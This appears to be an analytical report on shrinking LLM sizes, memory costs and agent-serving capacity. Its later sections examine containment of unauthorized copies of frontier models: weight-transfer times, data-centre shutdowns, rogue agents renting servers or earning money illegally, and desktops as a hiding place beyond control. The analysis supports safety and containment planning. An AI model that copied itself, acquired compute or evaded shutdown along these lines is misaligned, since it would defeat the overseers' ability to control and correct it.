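*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) states this kind of progress as a rule. It defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the number the model has. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 20-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

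In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk on running models locally, Osman (2026) cites the published version of the study, which covered 51 open models and five benchmarks. The study found that the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, the parameters needed for a given score fall by a factor of 11 per year.

The index scores provide a rough check of this rate. In each pair below, the newer, smaller model scores somewhat higher than the older one.

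| Older model | Newer model | Time between them | Reduction in parameters | Reduction per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 months | 9× | 9× |
| GPT-4, if it has 1.8 trillion | Gemma 3 27B | 24 months | 67× | 8× |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | Qwen3.5 35B | 13 months | 19× | 15× |

The pairs are hand-picked and the scores have wide margins of error, but the results are close to the published rate. They also share its main weakness, which is reliance on benchmarks that developers may have tuned their models for.

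The cost of using models has fallen at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates very roughly that a given level of capability becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. Smaller models are part of the reason, and newer models also need fewer tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

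*Densing Law of LLMs* expects the trend to continue for "a considerable period", but Epoch thinks there is probably a size below which models can't be strong general agents, however well developers train them. It does not estimate that size. Epoch also thinks heavily distilled models are more brittle.

### Facts take up as much room as before

Factual knowledge is the clearest limit to shrinking a model. Li used his test of obscure facts, which also serves to estimate the sizes of closed models, to check whether newer models store more facts per parameter. He compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and estimated how much scores rose per month for models of the same size.

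The estimated gain on rare facts was 0.13 percentage points per month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), compared with the 1.29 points expected if the densing law applied to them. The two reviewers who found serious errors in Li's first version also tested this result, using data up to April 2026. It held when they grouped the models by developer, left some out, and changed the scoring. They added that the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall, so Li's result limits where the law applies but does not refute it.

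Li also calculated the monthly gain at a fixed size on other tests. The figure for his own test differs here because his sample is slightly smaller.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |

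Scores have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. The reported gains on the first three tests may be somewhat overstated, because Li took the scores from the developers' own publications. The SimpleQA results support his conclusion but add little evidence, because they cover only ten models.

"No measurable gain" is also consistent with some progress. At the top of Li's interval, scores would rise by 4 points a year, enough to store the same facts in about half as many parameters each year. His central estimate implies a reduction of only about a fifth a year. Both are far slower than the elevenfold reduction for general benchmarks.

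By Li's fit, a typical open model needs about 620 billion parameters to match GPT-4's recall. At K3's precision, those parameters would take up roughly 350 GB, which is far too much for a graphics card but would fit on a 512 GB Mac Studio. The memory needed for this much factual knowledge has fallen since 2023 mainly because each parameter now takes fewer bits.

Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B has about a fifteenth as many parameters as Qwen3.5-397B, which came out only a few months earlier, yet Osman calls the smaller model better. According to the article that accompanies his talk, Alibaba's own figures show it scoring higher on some programming tests, but the larger model still scores higher on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

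### Whether search can replace stored facts

A small model doesn't have to remember the opening year of a minor museum if it can look it up. Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which looking up information worked for less popular facts that models failed to recall. A machine without an internet connection can also get some of this benefit, because the text of the English Wikipedia compresses to a few tens of gigabytes. The text can stay on an ordinary drive because the program reads only a few pages at a time.

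The retrieved text takes up little graphics memory. Five pages of 2,000 tokens each would add about 0.7 GB to the cache of Qwen3.6 27B. The model also has to process those pages before it answers, which takes time on a slow machine.

Search helps most when the question makes clear what to look for, and less when the model has to notice something on its own. For example, if a programmer asks why a program crashes, the cause might be a known fault in an obscure library. A model that remembers the fault can recognize it from the symptoms, but one that has never seen it may not think to search for it. Long tasks contain many such moments, and searching at every step would slow the work down.

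It is still unclear how much of the gap search closes in practice. Li left out scores that models achieved with search tools, and Epoch did not examine the question in its study of consumer cards. Search probably makes up for most of the missing facts in simple questions, but for far fewer in open-ended work. Developers can also choose which facts a small model stores. A programming model needs facts about common libraries far more than facts about small museums, so a limit on the total number of facts may not make it much worse.

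### One forecast for 2027

Osman predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM 5.2 by late 2027, and calls this conservative. This would be a future, smaller model, since GLM 5.2 itself has 744 billion total parameters and will never fit on the card. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, the same as GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

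The densing law supports his timing. Going from 744 billion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on the card takes a little over four halvings, or about 15 months at 3.5 months each, and he allowed 18. By the same arithmetic, a model as capable as K3 would fit on one card after about 21 months, in the spring of 2028.

This is only one practitioner's view. Osman runs a company that helps customers use models on their own hardware, so he benefits if people believe him. He says he once predicted that a 96 GB card would run a model of Claude Opus 4.5's quality, and that this came true within a few months, but he names no benchmark that others could use to check it. In December 2026, the best single-card model scored 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, about half of GLM 5.2's score in June, though changes to the index may explain part of the difference.

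The forecast is plausible for reasoning and programming benchmarks but unlikely to hold for factual knowledge. According to Li's fit, a model with 40 billion parameters would score about 20 points lower on obscure facts than one with 744 billion, and nothing in the data since 2023 suggests this gap will close by late 2027.

### The memory shortage

The price of memory has risen sharply, so lower memory requirements don't necessarily make a machine cheaper. Data centres and home computers depend on the same few memory makers, and demand from AI companies has left less for everyone else. Apple charged about $9,500 for a Mac Studio with 512 GB in March 2025. The version it began selling in October 2026 costs at least $22,299. The newer machine also has a faster chip, so memory doesn't account for the whole increase. The price of NVIDIA's DGX Spark rose from $3,999 at its launch in October 2025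 to $4,699.

Upgrading a current Mac from 256 GB to 512 GB of memory adds about $10,000 to $13,000 to the price, or $40 to $50 per GB. At that rate, enough memory for K3's weights would cost roughly $60,000 to $80,000. These retail prices include Apple's profit, so a company that buys memory in bulk would pay less.

Prices for older graphics cards are harder to judge. Osman says that used RTX 3090s sell for more than their original 2020 price of $1,499, but Stewart's June 2026 guide lists them at about $800. Osman's claim may reflect a brief peak or a particular market.

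The shortage affects large and small models differently. If the price per GB doubled in a year while the memory needed for a given benchmark score fell to a tenth, the memory for that score would cost a fifth as much. But the weights of the best open models have grown by a factor of at least 1.4 per year since 2024. At that rate, if the price per GB doubled in a year, the memory needed to hold them would become at least 2.8 times as expensive.

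## How many agents a machine can run, and what this means for containment

A server with eight GB300 GPUs can run about 50 agents on Kimi K3, each writing around 11 tokens per second. Two Mac Studios can run about one agent, on a smaller model. These hardware requirements matter for AI safety because they limit how many unauthorized copies of a frontier model could run, and where. An unauthorized copy is one that someone has stolen or that the model has made without permission.

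### What an agent reads and writes

Coding agents take in far more text than they produce. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) took Claude Code sessions recorded at SemiAnalysis and replayed them on several kinds of server. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 prompt tokens and the median answer had 413. One prompt in ten was longer than 272,000 tokens.

A second benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, uses shorter sessions. Its prompts average about 27,000 tokens and go up to 131,000 (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026), and its median answer is about 150 tokens (Artificial Analysis, *AA-AgentPerf*).

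In AgentX, more than 95% of each prompt comes from the prefix cache, so an 88,000-token request contains roughly 4,400 new tokens. A server with eight B200s running at 40% of its rated speed would process those in about 0.2 seconds. Without the cache, it would need more than 3 seconds to process the whole prompt for each request, and could write at most about 120 tokens per second across all its agents.

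### Agents on one server

The best measurement for K3 is the LMSYS test described earlier, in which 48 coding agents shared eight GB300s and received 541 tokens per second in total. Each agent got 11.3 tokens per second, or one 413-token answer every 37 seconds. With 100,000 tokens of context per agent, memory bandwidth would allow a total of about 2,800 tokens per second. The server reached 19% of that limit, close to the share K3 reaches with a single user.

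The following estimates extend this result to other context lengths. They assume that:

- The server runs K3 as released and divides the cache among its GPUs.
- The cache has room for 12.2 million tokens, as LMSYS measured.
- Output stays at 19% of the bandwidth ceiling.
- The router chooses experts at random.
- No agent ever pauses to wait for a tool.

| Context per agent | Agents that fit in memory | Agents at 10 tokens/s each |
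|---|---|---|
| 27,000 tokens | At most 230 | 70 |
| 88,000 | 139 | 60 |
| 272,000 | 45 | 43 |
| 1,048,576 | 11 | 11 |

In the first row, the fixed-size KDA tables fill the memory before the growing cache does. For short and medium texts, speed limits the number of agents more than memory does. An operator who accepted about 7 tokens per second could run all 139 agents in the second row. Real agents also wait for tools, and if they wait half the time, the server could run about 120 of them at 10 tokens per second. The 19% figure is the weakest assumption because it comes from one test with July 2026 software.

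Context length matters far more if the server can't reuse its cache. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of all the GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025 if they ran Kimi K2.6 and processed every prompt from the beginning. They could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

### A rack and a pair of desktops

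A rack with as many GPUs as nine servers would run about 540 agents at 88,000 tokens each if it were no more efficient than separate servers. NVIDIA's result on the AA-AgentPerf benchmark suggests that a rack can run more. It reports 57.5 agents per GB300 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 4,140 per rack. K3 uses 2.1 times as many parameters per token, so a similar setup might run about 2,000 K3 agents. This estimate assumes the benchmark's shorter sessions and a configuration that NVIDIA tuned itself. NVIDIA gives the required speed as 30 tokens per second, while Artificial Analysis lists 20 for its lowest tier.

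Two 512 GB Mac Studios can run Meta's Muse Spark Open at an estimated 25 to 31 tokens per second. At that speed, a 413-token answer takes 13 to 17 seconds, and processing the new part of the prompt adds at least 2 more. This is fast enough for one agent, or perhaps for two or three if each generates text while the others wait for tools. The pair could also hold a heavily compressed version of K3, but its reliability on long tasks is unknown.

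| Machine | Model | Agents | Tokens/s per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight GB300s | K3 | 50–60 | 10–11 |
| Rack of 72 GB300s | K3 | 500–2,000 | 10–30 |
| Two 512 GB Mac Studios | Muse Spark Open | 1 | 25–31 |

About 20 pairs of Macs, costing roughly $900,000, would generate as much text as one server. In all these figures, an agent is one running session, which may do much more or much less in an hour than a person.

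### The argument for containment through hardware

An unauthorized copy of a frontier model can't run without a machine large enough to hold it. K3 needs eight of NVIDIA's newest GPUs, or at least 16 older ones. The leading closed models may be about as large. Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as K3, but give no evidence.

Suitable servers are expensive, draw about 15 kW each and are mostly housed in data centres, whose operators control the power and the network. Transferring a 1.56 TB file of model weights takes three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, which gives the operators of a well-monitored network a chance to notice. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, therefore recommends stronger security for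 model weights.

If a copy of the model gets out anyway, it can do much more damage by running many copies of itself than by running alone, but that requires many of these servers for a long time. Data-centre operators could check who rents large systems and disconnect those running the model. They could stop most of the activity without finding every copy. This argument is strongest when the model runs on its developer's own machines, because one company can cut off its power and network access.

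It applies mainly to closed models. Anyone may download K3, so running it requires no theft, and hardware is the main obstacle left. As Mint points out, most people lack the computing power to use K3's full abilities.

### How many machines could hold K3

There are far more suitable machines than one might infer from the argument. Epoch AI's compute-crunch article puts sales by the end of 2025 at 1.5 million GB300 and 1.9 million GB200 GPUs. Another Epoch AI page puts cumulative production of the older H200 at about 2 million. The last column below shows how many copies of K3 these chips could hold if all of them were in suitable groups.

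| GPU | Number | Needed per copy of K3 | Possible copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 1.5 million | 8 | 188,000 |
| GB200 | 1.9 million | 16 | 119,000 |
| H200 | 2 million | 16 | 125,000 |
| **Total** | | | **About 430,000** |

These estimates are based mostly on revenue and prices, but they are in line with NVIDIA's statement, cited in Epoch AI's methodology, that it had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs (the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300) by October 2025. The table leaves out everything sold in 2026, as well as chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

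The older machines could run far fewer agents. According to NVIDIA, an H200 runs 1.4 agents per GPU with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a GB300 runs 41 times as many. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test itself and warns that a tuned version might do better. In Epoch AI's model, the difference is only a factor of eight, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). That model ignores differences in software, and K3 reached only about half the speed the model predicted for the GB300.

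Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If their share of these GPUs is the same, everyone else owns enough to run about 125,000 copies of K3. The five companies could therefore cut off most of the suitable hardware, but the rest would still be more than any plausible population of rogue agents needs.

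The world's capacity for running agents is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that it grew almost twice as fast as the world's 8-bit computing power. Much of the growth came from better chips, so the number of places where a copy could run has risen more slowly than the number of agents those places could support.

### What cutting off data centres would involve

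Operators can shut down a known server quickly, but a model that runs on many systems cannot be shut down at a single point, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes. Operators first have to know which servers to shut down. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated cabinet meeting about a cyberattack by rogue agents, in which working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the response. Disconnecting every large data centre would avoid the need to identify specific servers, but it would also cut off all the legitimate users.

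Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. He proposes containment for the first group, with automatic cut-offs for accidents and gradual escalation against a system that resists. For the second, he calls for investing in resilience beforehand to limit what an AI could attack. Agents running in a few known data centres seem to belong in the first group, while copies scattered over thousands of private machines would be closer to the second.

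More drastic measures look unattractive. In an assessment for RAND, Vermeer examined ways to respond to a rogue AI worldwide, including a nuclear electromagnetic pulse and shutting down the internet, and found significant limitations and risks in every option. A pulse would have highly uncertain effects on shielded equipment, and it could damage critical infrastructure and lead to nuclear escalation. These objections don't rule out isolating particular data centres, which is a much more limited step.

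### Servers are easy to rent

Anyone with enough money can rent the hardware. At the Runpod price given earlier, eight B300s cost about $72 per hour, or $52,000 a month. If 48 agents shared the server, each would need to earn only $1.50 per hour to cover the rent, while a single agent would have to earn the full $72.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has studied whether rogue agents could sustain themselves this way. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that such agents could earn substantial money illegally and obtain GPUs, and that shutting down hidden clusters would probably be impractical for authorities. METR nevertheless gave a separate evaluation threshold for this threat lower priority than tests of general autonomy. A second-hand summary is weak evidence,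 but the rental prices make the conclusion plausible for small clusters.

Large populations of agents are harder to hide. The rogue-replication version of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, has about 100,000 rogue copies running by November 2026. The table shows what populations of different sizes would need to run a model as large as K3, assuming 48 agents per server.

| Agents | Hardware | Cost | Power |
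|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Muse Spark Open) | Two Mac Studios | $44,600 to buy | 0.6 kW |
| 48 | 1 server | $630,000 a year | 15 kW |
| 1,000 | 21 servers | $13 million a year | 0.3 MW |
| 100,000 | About 2,100 servers | $1.3 billion a year | 31 MW |

With efficient racks, the largest population might need only a quarter as much hardware. Even without them, it would use about 0.5% of the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, so a shortage of machines wouldn't stop it. But very few customers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on GPUs, and cloud companies could check all of them. Splitting the spending among many small customers would attract less attention, but the copies would then depend on many providers failing to notice.

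### Desktops can run near-frontier models, slowly

Isolating data centres would not affect a model running on two Mac Studios in an office. They use less power than an electric heater, and their owner needs no cloud account. A pair could also hold a closed model at the low end of the estimated size range, since 1 trillion parameters in K3's format take up about 560 GB. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about a dozen such machines.

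But desktops are a poor way to run a large number of agents. If each agent needs two Macs, 100,000 agents would need 200,000 Macs costing about $4.5 billion, and Apple was already slow to deliver the 512 GB version in late 2026. Desktop hardware is therefore a serious gap in containing a handful of copies, but for now a minor one in containing thousands.

Some tasks don't need even that much speed. The cluster of four AMD desktops described earlier, which cost roughly $8,000 at 2025 prices, runs Kimi K2.5 at about 8 tokens per second. It would take at least a minute and a half to process 4,400 new tokens and write a 413-token answer, so it could complete fewer than 1,000 such requests a day, compared with more than 100,000 for the GB300 server. A thousand requests a day would still be enough to plan, write messages or work on a small programming task. K3 running from disk on a cheap computer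 would need more than three hours for one answer.

Unlike a large, fast population, a slow copy can't respond to events within seconds or try thousands of approaches at once, and defenders with ordinary servers can do far more work in the same time. But it may be able to do harm that requires patience more than a large amount of work, and it could move to faster hardware later. Disconnecting data centres limits how much unauthorized copies can do, but preventing even one from running requires protecting the weights.

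### Capable models keep getting smaller

The hardware barrier to running a model of any given ability lasts only a few years. The densing law discussed earlier implies that a model matching K3 on benchmarks would fit on a single $2,000 graphics card by spring 2028. The count of suitable GPUs above does not include gaming cards. Once a model of that size can sustain itself and cause serious harm, isolating data centres will no longer be enough to contain it.

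Small models are much less certain to reach that point soon, because they recall far fewer facts and remain largely untested on long tasks. Defenders will also have stronger models and many more copies of them. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on chips built with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the range for frontier models as 33 to 171 million at once. Even at the low end, the others would outnumber 100,000 rogue agents by more than 300 to one, if they remain under their operators' control.
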